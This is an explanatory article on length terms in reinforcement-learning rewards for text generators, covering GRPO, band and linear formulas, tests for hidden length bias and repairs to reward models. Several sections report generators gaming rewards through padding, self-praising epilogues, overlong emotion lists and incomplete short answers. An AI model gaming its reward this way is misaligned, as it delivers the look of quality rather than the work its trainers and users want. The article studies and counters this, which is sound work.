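# Length bands and continuous length rewards in reinforcement learning for text generators

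## What a length reward is and how a generator learns from it

In reinforcement learning, a language model writes an output, a scoring program grades it, and an update makes outputs like the better-graded ones more likely. The model in training is the generator, which much of the literature calls the policy, and one complete output sampled from it is a rollout. A length reward is any part of the grade that depends on how long the output is. A continuous length reward changes with every extra token (a word or a piece of one), while a band adds a fixed amount to the grade of any output inside a range of lengths.

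Suppose the prompt asks for a ghost story of about 800 words, and the generator produces four rollouts. The first is a 60-word synopsis. The second is an 800-word story that satisfies the prompt. The third tells the same story in 2,000 words, mostly by continuing after the story has ended. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) lists typical forms of such padding: repeated epilogues, coda scenes, and time jumps that add no new conflict and restate the theme. The fourth repeats itself until it reaches an 8,000-word limit.

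These are four simple examples of length terms. The rising bonus adds 1 point per thousand words, and the falling penalty subtracts the same amount. The binary band gives 1 point only to texts between 600 and 1,000 words. The tolerance band also gives 1 point in that range, but below 600 words the reward shrinks in proportion to the length, and above 1,000 words it falls in a straight line to zero at 3,000 words.

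| Output | Words | Rising bonus | Falling penalty | Binary band | Tolerance band |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too short | 60 | 0.06 | −0.06 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Apt | 800 | 0.80 | −0.80 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Padded | 2,000 | 2.00 | −2.00 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Endless | 8,000 | 8.00 | −8.00 | 0 | 0.00 |

Only the two bands score the apt story highest. The bonus gives the endless story ten times the apt story's reward, and the penalty gives the synopsis the best score. The binary band gives all three bad outputs zero, while the tolerance band scores the padded story well above the synopsis, which may or may not be what the trainer wants. None of the columns depends on how good the story is, so a length term is normally used alongside a grade for quality.

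### The training loop

Most of the recipes below use a loop that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced under the name group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO. It goes like this:

1. Take a batch of prompts, and sample a group of rollouts from the generator for each one.
2. Give every rollout a reward, which is a single number.
3. Compare each reward with the average for the same prompt.
4. Adjust the generator so that the tokens of above-average rollouts become more probable and those of below-average rollouts less probable.
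5. Repeat with the adjusted generator.

Group sizes vary. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 outputs per question, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on DeepSeek's reasoning model, sampled 16. Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, a recipe for teaching a small model to write stories, used five outputs plus one human-written story. Two mechanisms keep the updates modest. Clipping limits how far one update can push a token's probability, and a KL penalty, with weight β, penalizes the generator for drifting from its starting model. Some recipes drop the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), an open recipe for training on mathematics, does so on the ground that a reasoning model has to move far from its starting model anyway.

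In the basic version of GRPO, every token in a rollout gets the same advantage. If the padded ghost story scores above average, its good opening and its third epilogue both become more likely. The update doesn't identify which part earned the reward, so the generator can learn to leave out the epilogues only through comparison across many rollouts.

### Where the score comes from

The task reward, C, is the part of the reward that grades the work. For some tasks, a short program called an automatic checker can compute it. The checker can be wrong only where its rules are wrong. *DeepSeek-R1* checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against the known answer, and runs code against test cases. *DAPO* gives +1 for a correct answer and −1 for anything else.

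No such program exists for a ghost story, so trainers use a reward model, a second neural network that reads a prompt and an output and returns a score. It learns from comparisons between texts. *RLMR* (2025), a recipe for creative writing, used 200,000 examples, each with a prompt and two responses, from which human annotators had picked the better one. Training adjusts the reward model so that it usually gives the preferred response a higher score. The score estimates human taste and reflects any patterns in the annotators' choices, including those related to length. DeepSeek's researchers used reward models only for general helpfulness and safety, not for reasoning tasks, because they had seen generators exploit them in large training runs.

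Rajendhran and colleagues prompt a large general-purpose language model to act as judge instead of using a trained reward model. The judge's rubric covers plot, character, voice and a list of typical faults. When considering length, this judge can be grouped with reward models because its score is also subjective.

### Adding length to the reward

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping*, put a number of existing methods into one formula:

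R = C + λS

R is the total reward, S is the length term, and λ is the weight on S, which sets how much length counts relative to quality. With λ = 0.1, the binary band in the table adds 0.1 to the apt story's reward, a small effect. With the same λ, the rising bonus adds 0.8 to the endless story's reward, which could easily outweigh the difference in quality between a good story and a bad one.

GRPO then turns rewards into advantages. The advantage of a rollout is

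A = (r − mean) / std

where r is the reward of that rollout, and the mean and standard deviation are those of its group. A positive A reinforces the rollout and a negative A discourages it. As the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the advantage is entirely a matter of how an output compares with its peers for the same prompt.

Suppose the four ghost stories are scored with no length term, so that r = C, and a reward model gives the synopsis 0.15, the apt story 0.85, the padded one 0.55 and the endless one 0.45. The mean is 0.50. The differences from the mean are −0.35, +0.35, +0.05 and −0.05, and their standard deviation is 0.25. Dividing the differences by the standard deviation gives advantages of −1.4, +1.4, +0.2 and −0.2. The update pushes the generator strongly towards the apt story and away from the synopsis. It also pushes slightly towards the padded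 story, because 0.55 is above the group's average. With a length term, r becomes C + λS and the rest of the procedure stays the same. However, dividing by the standard deviation can give a small length term a larger effect than its λ suggests.

### The forms of length term

L is the length of an output. Its unit varies by recipe. Work on reasoning generally uses tokens, while a method in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Conference on Knowledge, Information and Creativity Support* (2025) uses words for English and characters for Japanese, because users think in those units.

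The linear term is the simplest:

S = L (a bonus) or S = −L (a penalty)

*Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (Li, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gives R − λL as a typical length penalty. Length bonuses often have a cap. For example, *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) uses min(L/50, 1), which rises until the explanation reaches 50 words and then stays flat.

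A distance term charges for missing a target length T in either direction:

S = −|L − T|

*L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) adds an instruction to think for T tokens to each mathematics problem, with T drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. A correct answer earns 1, and each token above or below T subtracts 0.0003, so a miss of 1,000 tokens lowers the reward by 0.3. The penalty applies even when the generator solves the problem in fewer tokens than requested, because the aim is to match the requested length. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) uses the same formula with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. *LARFT* (2026) divides the miss by the target and then maps the result onto a reward between 0 and 1, so a 100-word miss affects the reward more for a 200-word request than for a 2,000-word one.

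The binary band has a lower edge a and an upper edge b:

S = 1 if a ≤ L ≤ b, otherwise 0

A length band wide enough to exclude only absurd lengths is a sanity band. For the ghost story, 150 to 4,000 words would work. That band would reject the synopsis and the endless loop, but it would give the padded story the same reward as the apt one.

A tolerance band keeps the flat middle but gives the generator something to climb when it is outside. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a recipe for very long texts, has straight slopes:

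S = 1 if a ≤ L ≤ b; L/a if L < a; (M − L)/(M − b) if L > b

Here M is the length at which the reward reaches zero. In *ACE-RL* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025), the reward decays exponentially once the length differs from the target by more than a set percentage. Rajendhran and colleagues use a penalty that is zero inside an asymmetric band. The band runs from 15% below the target to 25% above it, but always extends at least 350 words below and 600 above. A request for 800 words therefore gets a band from 450 to 1,400 words, whereas the percentages alone would give 680 to 1,000.

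The band can be based on a reference text instead of the prompt. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains models to imitate the human side of a conversation and bases the band on the length of the real human reply. One setting allows 0.8 to 1.1 times that length, and another allows 0.6 to 1.4 times. The penalty for falling outside the band is capped, and it is heavier for replies that are too short than for those that are too long.

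The step reward is a band with one edge:

S = 1 if L ≤ T, otherwise 0 (or the reverse, for a minimum length)

Liu and colleagues add 0.5 to the reward for answers within a target length, but only if the answers are correct. Restricting the bonus to correct answers is called correctness gating. Step changes in reward at the short end of the length range are usually penalties. For example, the recipe for medical explanations subtracts 0.3 from the reward for any output under five words.

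The penalty can also grow along a ramp instead of jumping in a single step. In *DAPO*, the length term is zero up to 16,384 tokens, falls to −1 over the next 4,096, and stays there. *ReSPO* (2026) uses the same shape, but the penalty starts after 4,096 tokens and reaches −1 at 8,192. A correct answer of 8,192 tokens then earns 1 − 1 = 0, which is still better than the −1 for a short wrong answer.

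Truncation is harsher. It replaces the reward of an overlong output with that of a failure:

R = C if L ≤ T, otherwise the reward for a failed answer

Under truncation, a long correct answer loses its whole reward, whereas a step would only withhold a bonus. Truncation is also the easiest length term to include by accident, because every training run has a maximum output length and, according to *DAPO*, the default is to give a punitive reward to any output that exceeds it.

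Some length rewards have no fixed target length and instead compare each rollout's length with the others in its group. In the version that Liu and colleagues attribute to the Kimi k1.5 model, the shortest rollout gets +0.5 if it is correct, the longest gets −0.5, and the rest fall in between. A wrong answer gets no bonus for being short, but it can still be penalized for being long.

Finally, a few recipes multiply the task reward by a length factor instead of adding a length term as the formula above does. Li and colleagues scale the task reward down as an output grows relative to its group's average length, so an output with no task reward gains nothing from being short. *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026), on a model that transcribes page images, combines both methods. A multiplying gate reduces the credit for content when the output is far too short or far too long, and a separate penalty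 applies only to overlong outputs. According to the report, a penalty for short outputs could give an empty page a higher reward than half a page of correct text.

### Why trainers add them

In work on reasoning, the most common reason for using a length reward is cost. Aggarwal and Welleck point to outputs that run to tens of thousands of tokens, and whoever operates the model pays for each token. Li and colleagues call this growth length inflation when it brings no proportional gain in quality. They trace it to reward models that score long answers too highly and to reasoning that continues at length for a slightly better chance of a correct answer. Penalties, steps and truncation are all meant to limit this growth.

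Padded text is also tedious to read, even when it is free. In creative writing, generators can write too little as well as too much, and a single length penalty or bonus cannot correct both problems. *UniCreative* (2026) describes generators that tend to write stories that are too short when the task is a long narrative, and to be wordy when the task is a short piece.

When a user asks for a specific length, such as 800 words, the reward can depend on how far the output is from that target or whether it falls within a tolerance band around it. *Prompt-Based Length Controlled Generation with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) has separate formulas for "more than", "less than", "equal to" and "between". The method in the 2025 conference proceedings adds "about", along with a penalty for falling too far below a maximum, because a three-word output would otherwise fully satisfy a 300-word limit.

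The last reason for a length reward is to prevent unusable output. Chen and colleagues introduced theirs because existing models tend either to answer too briefly or to repeat themselves endlessly. Rajendhran and colleagues, in addition to using a tolerance band, penalize any story under 150 words and give it no reward for quality. A sanity band is enough for this purpose, because the length term only has to rule out extreme lengths.

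Length gaming is earning reward by changing the length of an output without doing the task better. A generator does this when it writes the synopsis to reduce a length penalty, or the endless story to increase a length bonus.

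## Checking whether length is already being rewarded

A generator can exploit length even without a length term, because the task reward C and the update computed from it may already depend on length. Trainers who add a length term without checking for this can't know what effect it will have. A penalty might only cancel a reward model's preference for long answers, and a bonus might strengthen it.

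### Reward models that prefer long answers

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the gain from reinforcement learning comes from length. They trained Llama-7B, now a very old model, with PPO, which estimates the expected reward with a second network instead of averaging over a group. They used three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of long answers to open questions, Stack infers preferences from upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote one reply to be helpful and the other to be unhelpful.

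For each dataset they first trained the generator against an ordinary reward model. Then they replaced the reward model with a formula:

R = 1 − |L/T − 1|

This term measures how far an answer's length is from a target T, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. It contains no information about the question or the quality of the answer. The KL penalty stayed in place. A panel of language models that simulates human annotators then compared each trained generator with the starting one on 500 prompts per dataset, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement.

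| Dataset | Mean tokens before training | Mean tokens after training on the reward model | Win rate, reward model | Win rate, length-only reward | Win rate, longest of 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 58% | 56% | 48% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 63% | 64% | 52% |

The length-only reward came within two points of the reward model on every dataset. The last column suggests that this is not simply because the judges like long answers. For that column, the starting generator wrote eight answers and the longest was entered in the comparison. On WebGPT and RLCD these answers were longer than the length-only generator's (141 tokens against 118, and 117 against 98), but they won much less often.

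Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains the difference. Repetitive text would take the generator far from its starting point, so a generator that has to write more without drifting may learn to write more descriptively. When they removed the KL penalty, outputs on these two datasets grew to more than 160 tokens and the win rates fell to 53% and 51%. The experiment shows that these reward models added almost nothing the judges could detect beyond what a simple length target achieves, but it doesn't show that length is all that matters to the judges.

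A second analysis supports this. The researchers sorted outputs from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide, and compared rewards only within each bucket. Any improvement within a bucket can't be due to a shift towards longer outputs. This improvement made up 2% of the total reward gain on WebGPT, 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack. The Stack outputs were already close to the length limit, so they had less room to gain reward by getting longer.

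The preference data favour longer answers only slightly. The longer answer was preferred in 55.7% of WebGPT pairs, 59.6% of Stack pairs and 63.1% of RLCD pairs. The reward models amplified this preference. Among eight outputs for the same prompt, the average correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Each reward model stayed close to undecided on most of its training pairs. When it ranked a pair confidently, it usually favoured the longer answer, even when that ranking was wrong. The models seem to have learned to favour length from a fairly small set of easy pairs.

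These results come from small models and short answers, but later work found similar problems in stronger models and longer texts. In *Writing-Zero*, Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-32B-Base on creative writing in two ways. One run used GRPO with a conventional reward model that gives each text a single score. The other used a reward model that critiques two texts before scoring both, and an algorithm that compares each rollout with a random one from its group.

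Responses had a mean length of 1,872 in the first run and 1,292 in the second. Of the 580 units of difference, 359 came from redundant explanation, meaning passages after the actual work that praise it or describe how well it meets the request. These passages had a mean length of 417 in the first run and 58 in the second. The runs used different algorithms as well as different reward models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference the reward model caused.

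Testing the reward models on held-out pairs wouldn't have revealed the problem. The conventional model agreed with the recorded preference in 64.7% of one set of creative-writing pairs, compared with 57.5% for the critique-writing model. A reward model can rank ordinary texts well and still give high scores to the unusual texts that a generator produces during training.

Total length can also hide which part of the output is growing. Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains*, trained generators that write their reasoning in one marked block and their answer in another. A reward model scored the open-ended tasks. Without a length penalty, the answers grew rapidly while the reasoning stayed about as long as before. Someone who saw only the total might have taken the growth as a sign of deeper reasoning, as researchers often do in mathematics.

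The researchers added a penalty that starts when the answer is more than 512 tokens longer than the reasoning, and another for answers above 1,024 tokens. The reasoning and the answers then grew together, which a penalty on the gap between them doesn't prevent, but the answers were shorter than without the penalties. This worked when the training data also included mathematics and science problems with checkable answers. In a run on open-ended tasks alone, both parts grew abruptly after about 50 steps despite the penalties, and the researchers stopped the run at around step 150.

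For stories, the clearest evidence comes from *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. Every five training steps, its method, Dynalize, gives a language model 32 recent rollouts with their reward scores, each marked as above or below its group's average. The language model looks for undesirable habits that the reward model seems to encourage and writes at most one new penalty. A second language model then checks every rollout and subtracts 0.5 for each listed habit it finds.

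Four of the first seven penalties for stories concerned length. The first, at step 25, was for padded stories of well over 2,000 words. Three more followed by step 50, including one for sentimental summaries after the story has ended. Without any penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the score on an external writing benchmark fell from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. With the penalties, the benchmark score ended at 60.5. The improvement can't be credited to the length penalties alone, since others dealt with problems like garbled text and contradictory dialogue. A language model decided which stories were too long.

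### Metrics that pay for more items

An automatic metric can favour length without any learned preference. In *AffectGPT-RL*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to name the emotions a person shows in a video, with no fixed list of labels. The reward compares the model's words with human labels using emotion wheels, diagrams that group related emotions. Synonyms don't affect the score, and each extra word is another chance to match a label. The model learned to write long lists of emotions.

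The fix was to multiply the reward by a factor that shrinks as the list grows beyond the number of human labels. The researchers tried three such factors. If there are three human labels and the generator lists six emotions, the strictest factor is 1/(6 − 3 + 1) = 0.25, the middle one is 3/6 = 0.5, and the loosest is log 3/log 6, or about 0.61. But if there is only one human label, the loosest factor removes the entire reward for a single extra word, because log 1 = 0.

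All three factors ended the overlong lists. The test score was 68.39 without a factor, and 68.05, 67.79 and 67.60 with the loosest, middle and strictest factor. The strictest also caused what the researchers call reward degradation. These scores varied by up to about a quarter of a point across repeated runs, so the ranking of the three is uncertain. Using any of them lowers the score only slightly, and this may not be a real loss, because the test score comes from the same kind of metric that rewards extra words.

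Any score that counts hits and ignores misses, such as a rubric that gives a point for every relevant fact, can also reward length. In such cases, subtracting points for wrong or redundant items makes more sense than penalizing length in general.

### Pressure towards short outputs

Hidden pressure can also favour short outputs. In *Beyond Monolithic Rewards*, Gulhane and Indurthi (2025) trained models to answer questions about images, using a checker where the answer was verifiable and a learned score elsewhere. The accuracy reward rose during training while the outputs steadily shrank. The trained model gave shorter answers than the supervised fine-tuning baseline, and Gulhane and Indurthi report that many were incomplete or wrong.

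Their remedy penalizes wrong answers that are shorter than the shortest correct answer in the same group. If the shortest correct answer has 120 tokens, a wrong answer of 40 tokens is penalized for the missing 80, up to a maximum. Short correct answers and long wrong answers are not penalized. With the penalty, response length stabilized.

This case is harder to interpret than the others, because a generator that improves by becoming more accurate and dropping unnecessary steps also produces shorter outputs as its reward rises. The incomplete answers suggest gaming here, and the curves alone wouldn't have been enough to tell. The loss function can also shorten outputs regardless of the reward.

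### Length pressure from the algorithm

Suppose a checker gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and that the update treats every token equally. The average length then moves towards that of the correct rollouts. To a first approximation, the change in mean length for a prompt is proportional to

p(1 − p) × (mean length of correct rollouts − mean length of wrong rollouts)

where p is the share of correct rollouts. Outputs grow only if the correct ones are longer than the wrong ones. If half the rollouts are correct, with a mean of 1,200 tokens against 1,000 for the wrong ones, the expression is 0.25 × 200 = 50, and length rises. If the wrong ones are longer by the same amount, it is −50, and length falls. When all rollouts are correct, or all are wrong, there is no pressure in either direction.

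The choice of problems therefore acts as a kind of length reward. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained the same image-and-text model on two selections of data. Outputs became much shorter with a broad set of science and diagram questions, but grew longer when they added mathematics problems that need longer reasoning. Truncation also pushes length down, because answers cut off for being too long count as wrong.

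The original GRPO gives tokens different weights depending on the length of their rollout. It averages the loss over the tokens of each rollout before averaging over rollouts, so each token in a rollout with advantage A and length L has the weight A/L. If two correct rollouts have an advantage of +1, each token gets a weight of 0.005 in a rollout of 200 tokens and 0.001 in one of 1,000. The short solution is therefore reinforced five times as strongly per token. If both rollouts are wrong and have an advantage of −1, the short one is discouraged five times as strongly per token. This favors short outputs among correct ones and long outputs among wrong ones. As a result, outputs get shorter when accuracy is high and longer when it is low, even if the reward doesn't depend on length.

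Liu, Yin and colleagues argue that the two effects roughly cancel out in GRPO, but not in GSPO, a variant that clips whole rollouts instead of single tokens. In their setup, GSPO clips more wrong rollouts than correct ones, so the correct ones dominate the update and the outputs keep getting shorter. To test this, they trained one model twice and changed only the loss function. Its outputs became longer with GRPO and shorter with GSPO.

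Their correction, called LUSPO, multiplies each rollout's loss by its length, which cancels the division. Compared with GSPO, LUSPO raised mean output length on the validation set from 2,611 to 3,940 for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 6,757 to 11,014 for a 30-billion-parameter one. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the smaller model's score rose from 11.8 to 14.7 and the larger one's from 76.7 to 83.6. All these runs included the same small penalty for outputs near the length limit, so the penalty doesn't explain the difference. GSPO's hidden bias towards short outputs was lowering accuracy, and a length bonus would have been a poor substitute for correcting the loss.

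Output length can still change after the loss is corrected. *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) averages the loss over all tokens in the group, as *DAPO* does, which also removes the division by each rollout's own length. Outputs still grew longer during ordinary GRPO training on mathematics.

*Cliff* also shows how partial credit can reward length by accident. A teacher model finds the first mistake in each wrong solution, and training treats the tokens before it more favourably than those after it. Han and colleagues tried different amounts of credit for the part before the mistake. With no extra credit, average accuracy was 65.66% and average length 1,506. With as much credit as a correct solution gets, accuracy fell to 63.98% and length rose to 1,959. They explain that a generator can collect this credit by adding correct but useless steps before it reaches the difficult part. They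 chose to give no extra credit and to treat any solution over the length limit as wrong from its first token.

Ordinary GRPO had the shortest outputs in this comparison, at 1,279, and the lowest accuracy, at 61.68%. The increase from 1,279 to 1,506 came with better results, while the further increase to 1,959 came with worse ones. Growth in length is a reason to look more closely, but it doesn't prove gaming.

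### How to test for it

The tests below are ordered from least to most compute. The first two need no training, and the other two need a short training run with every length term switched off. The maximum output length should match that of the planned run, because truncation affects the result.

1. Correlate reward with length within each prompt. Sample eight or more outputs per prompt, calculate the correlation for each prompt separately, and average the results. Pooling all the outputs would be misleading, because some prompts simply need longer answers than others.

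The plots are important as well, because one runaway output can hide a clear trend among the rest. For the four ghost stories in the previous section, with quality scores of 0.15, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.45, the correlation is −0.01, but it rises to +0.45 without the endless story. Outputs that hit the limit should therefore be examined separately. A positive correlation doesn't prove bias, since the longer answers may be better.

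2. Score padded and trimmed copies of the same text. This separates length from quality, which the first test can't do. For the padded copy, add material that contributes nothing, such as a second epilogue or a paragraph about how well the story fulfils the request. If the padded copy scores higher, the reward model is paying for padding.

The padded copies should use several kinds of padding, because a reward model may penalize plain repetition but still reward self-praise. The trimmed copy should lack something the text needs, such as the scene that explains the ending. If the score doesn't drop, the generator can leave such things out without losing reward. For a metric that counts items, the padded copy should add synonyms and plausible guesses to a correct list.

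3. Train a length-only baseline. Replace C with a distance term and keep everything else the same, including the KL penalty. Set the target so that the outputs end up about as long as those of the ordinary run, then have people or a judge model compare the two. If they can't tell which is better, there is no evidence that C taught the generator anything except length. It is also worth entering the longest of eight samples from the starting model, as Singhal and colleagues did, to find out whether the judge just prefers long texts.

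4. Plot length by outcome. During a short run, track the mean length of correct and wrong rollouts separately. If there is no checker, use rollouts above and below their group's average reward. Reasoning, answer and closing remarks should each have their own curve.

If correct rollouts are longer than incorrect ones and outputs are growing, the reward is enough to explain the growth. If outputs are shrinking even though correct rollouts are longer, the reward is favoring longer outputs, so the first thing to check is how the loss is averaged and clipped.

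The fourth test is especially useful because the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is how the loss is averaged, changing that takes a line or two of code and should be done before adding any length term. If the metric is flawed, it needs to be replaced with a better one. If the cause is the reward model, the problem is difficult to fix.

### Repairing the reward model

A trainer whose reward model overvalues length can subtract a length penalty or try to fix the reward model. Singhal and colleagues tried both. Their penalty increased linearly with length and was scaled to the spread of the rewards. On WebGPT and Stack, training failed and the reward didn't improve. On RLCD, mean length fell from 94 to 72 tokens, but judges preferred the penalized generator's answers to those of the generator trained without the penalty only 44% of the time. If the reward model has mostly learned to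 reward length, a penalty that cancels this effect leaves the generator with little to learn from.

The simplest fix is to balance the training data by discarding pairs until, for each size of length difference, the longer answer wins as often as the shorter one. This worked very well on Stack, where the correlation between reward and length went from 0.55 to −0.09, the trained generator wrote 148 tokens on average instead of 257, and the judges preferred its answers 57% of the time. On RLCD the correlation hardly changed, from 0.67 to 0.62. On WebGPT the correlation disappeared, but the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing, and the generator could not be trained with that reward model.

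The researchers also tried an indirect repair. They added pairs in which a poor answer to the right question is preferred to a good answer to a different question, so that the reward has to depend on content. The correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.43, and accuracy was the same or slightly better. The effect on the trained generators was mixed, with win rates against the ordinary run of 49% on WebGPT, 58% on Stack and 44% on RLCD.

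Later methods separate length from quality more deliberately. ODIN, from 2024, gives the reward model two outputs, or heads, on top of a shared network. Training makes one head's score follow length and keeps the other's uncorrelated with it. The generator then trains only on the second score. A method presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 trains on counterfactual pairs. Some pairs have similar content at different lengths, as in the padding test, and others have different content at similar lengths.

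The main objection to such repairs is that some readers want longer answers. In all three of the 2023 datasets, the longer answer was preferred more than half the time, and Singhal and colleagues accept that length can reflect how informative an answer is. A student who asks for an explanation of photosynthesis before an exam will probably prefer two pages to two lines, but someone who asks for the capital of Peru will not. A reward model that either ignores length or always favours it would get one of these cases wrong. A method in the 2025 Findings of NAACL, a computational linguistics conference, therefore lets the preferred length depend on the prompt. This seems to me the right goal for chat, where the appropriate length varies widely, though it requires more of the preference data than removing the correlation with length does.

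Repairs can also fail because the generator learns to exploit something else. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* describes a retraining experiment in clinical counselling, where the generator replies to a patient as a counsellor. The researchers added about 15,000 pairs of replies from earlier training to the roughly 30,000 original examples and trained a new reward model. Each added pair had a good reply with none of the known bad habits and another reply with at least one. The new model's accuracy on test pairs was 78.61%, almost the same as the earlier model's 78.48%.

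A generator trained on the new reward model improved at first on the external benchmark but still got worse later, while its reward kept rising. When the researchers ran Dynalize with the new reward model, most of the habits it found were different from the earlier ones. Several were new forms of padding, such as long hypothetical scenarios, but one was a curt sign-off like "Night." that ignored what the patient had shared. A trainer who repairs a reward model should therefore repeat the padding and trimming tests on outputs from the newly trained generator, since the old examples will mostly show that the old problems are gone.

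Training still needs a length term after the reward model's length bias has been corrected. A reward model whose scores don't depend on length won't enforce a request for 800 words, and its training data may not have included anything like 8,000 words of repetitive output. To handle these cases, the trainer has to specify which lengths are acceptable, and how they are specified determines what lengths the generator learns to produce.

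## What bands and continuous rewards each make the generator aim for

When training includes a KL penalty, a short formula describes the generator that would score best. A trainer can use it to work out which lengths a term favours before starting a run.

Training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the generator's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. For a prompt x, the best possible generator writes output y with probability

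π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x,y)/β) / Z

Here π_ref is the starting model, R is the total reward, and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) interpret this formula as Bayes' rule, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence that updates it.

The proof is short. Solving the formula for R gives R = β·log(Z·π*/π_ref). Putting this into the training objective for an arbitrary generator q gives

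E_q[R] − β·KL(q‖π_ref) = β·log Z − β·KL(q‖π*)

where E_q is the average over q's outputs. The term β·log Z is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the objective is highest when q = π*. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives this and several related results from a single equation.

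Z cancels out when we compare two outputs for the same prompt:

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂) · exp((R₁ − R₂)/β)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that linear differences in reward therefore become exponential differences in probability. With β = 0.1, a reward that is higher by 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. With β = 0.001, the same difference multiplies them by e¹⁰⁰, which leaves effectively one output.

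Since R = C + λS, the exponential is the product of exp(C/β) and exp(λS/β). The length term therefore multiplies each output's probability by a factor that depends only on its length, not its quality.

### Four lengths

Suppose a generator is initially equally likely to write 100, 200, 400 or 800 tokens, all four outputs have the same task reward, and β = 0.1. A linear bonus of 0.2 per thousand tokens gives the 800-token output 0.16 and the 100-token output 0.02. A binary band from 150 to 500 tokens gives 0.2 to the two middle outputs and nothing to the others. The table shows the probabilities at the optimum under each term, before and after the term is doubled.

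| Tokens | Start | Bonus, 0.2 per 1,000 | Bonus, 0.4 per 1,000 | Band worth 0.2 | Band worth 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25% | 12.3% | 4.5% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| 200 | 25% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 44.0% | 49.1% |
| 400 | 25% | 22.5% | 14.9% | 44.0% | 49.1% |
| 800 | 25% | 50.1% | 73.9% | 6.0% | 0.9% |
| Mean length | 375 | 533 | 669 | 318 | 303 |

Doubling the bonus raises the mean by another 136 tokens, and nearly three quarters of all outputs now have the maximum length of 800 tokens. A still larger bonus would move almost all outputs to that length. Doubling the weight of the band reward only makes outputs outside the band rarer. The 200-token and 400-token outputs stay equally likely at any weight, so the mean approaches 300 tokens as the weight increases.

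Setting the weight of a linear bonus wrong therefore changes how long the outputs are, whereas setting the weight of a band wrong mostly changes how often the generator misses the range. Length is just as sensitive to the weight of a linear penalty, which makes outputs shorter. At 0.2 per thousand tokens, the penalty gives the four lengths 38%, 31%, 21% and 9%, with a mean of 260.

An uncapped bonus can have no optimum. The formula holds only if the average of exp(R/β) over the starting model's outputs is finite. Dymetman notes that a reward with an upper bound always meets this condition. Bands and penalties have an upper bound, but a linear bonus doesn't.

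To see when it fails, suppose the starting model has a fixed chance of stopping after each token. In the example, the smaller bonus multiplies an output's probability by e^0.002, or about 1.002, for every extra token. If the chance of stopping is 1%, the mean length starts at 100 tokens. Each extra token then multiplies the probability by 0.99 × 1.002, which is below 1, so longer outputs remain less likely than shorter ones and the mean rises to about 125 tokens. If the chance of stopping is 0.1%, the mean length starts at 1,000 tokens. The product is now 0.999 × 1.002, which is slightly above 1, so every length is more likely than the one before it and only the maximum output length limits growth.

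### What decides the length inside a band

The four lengths were equally likely at the start, which is rarely true of a real generator. GX-Chen and colleagues observe that two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had in the starting model, however small β is. A band therefore doesn't spread outputs evenly over its range or pull them towards the middle. If a generator starts out writing 200-token answers fifty times as often as 400-token ones, a band that contains both lengths leaves the ratio at fifty to one.

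*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) analyses rewards that, like a binary band, give 1 for a valid output and 0 for any other. As β shrinks, the optimum approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with its invalid outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up. For a band, sampling from the filtered model is equivalent to sampling from the starting model and discarding every text of the wrong length.

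Differences in task reward change the odds inside the band. If the 200-token answer's task reward is 0.03 higher than the 400-token answer's, the shorter answer becomes e^(0.03/0.1) = 1.35 times as likely as the longer one with the band. With the bonus of 0.2 per thousand tokens, the longer answer earns an extra 0.04, which outweighs its lower task reward and makes it about 1.1 times as likely as the shorter one.

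This is the main argument for bands, but it depends on C. If C comes from a reward model that favours longer outputs, a band doesn't counter that bias until outputs pass its upper edge. Suppose the reward model adds an unwarranted 0.2 per thousand tokens, and the trainer adds the band worth 0.2. The four lengths then have probabilities of 3.6%, 32.8%, 48.9% and 14.7%. The band has cut the share of 800-token outputs from half to about a seventh, but the longer of the two permitted lengths is now clearly the most likely. With more possible lengths and a stronger bias, outputs would cluster towards 500 tokens.

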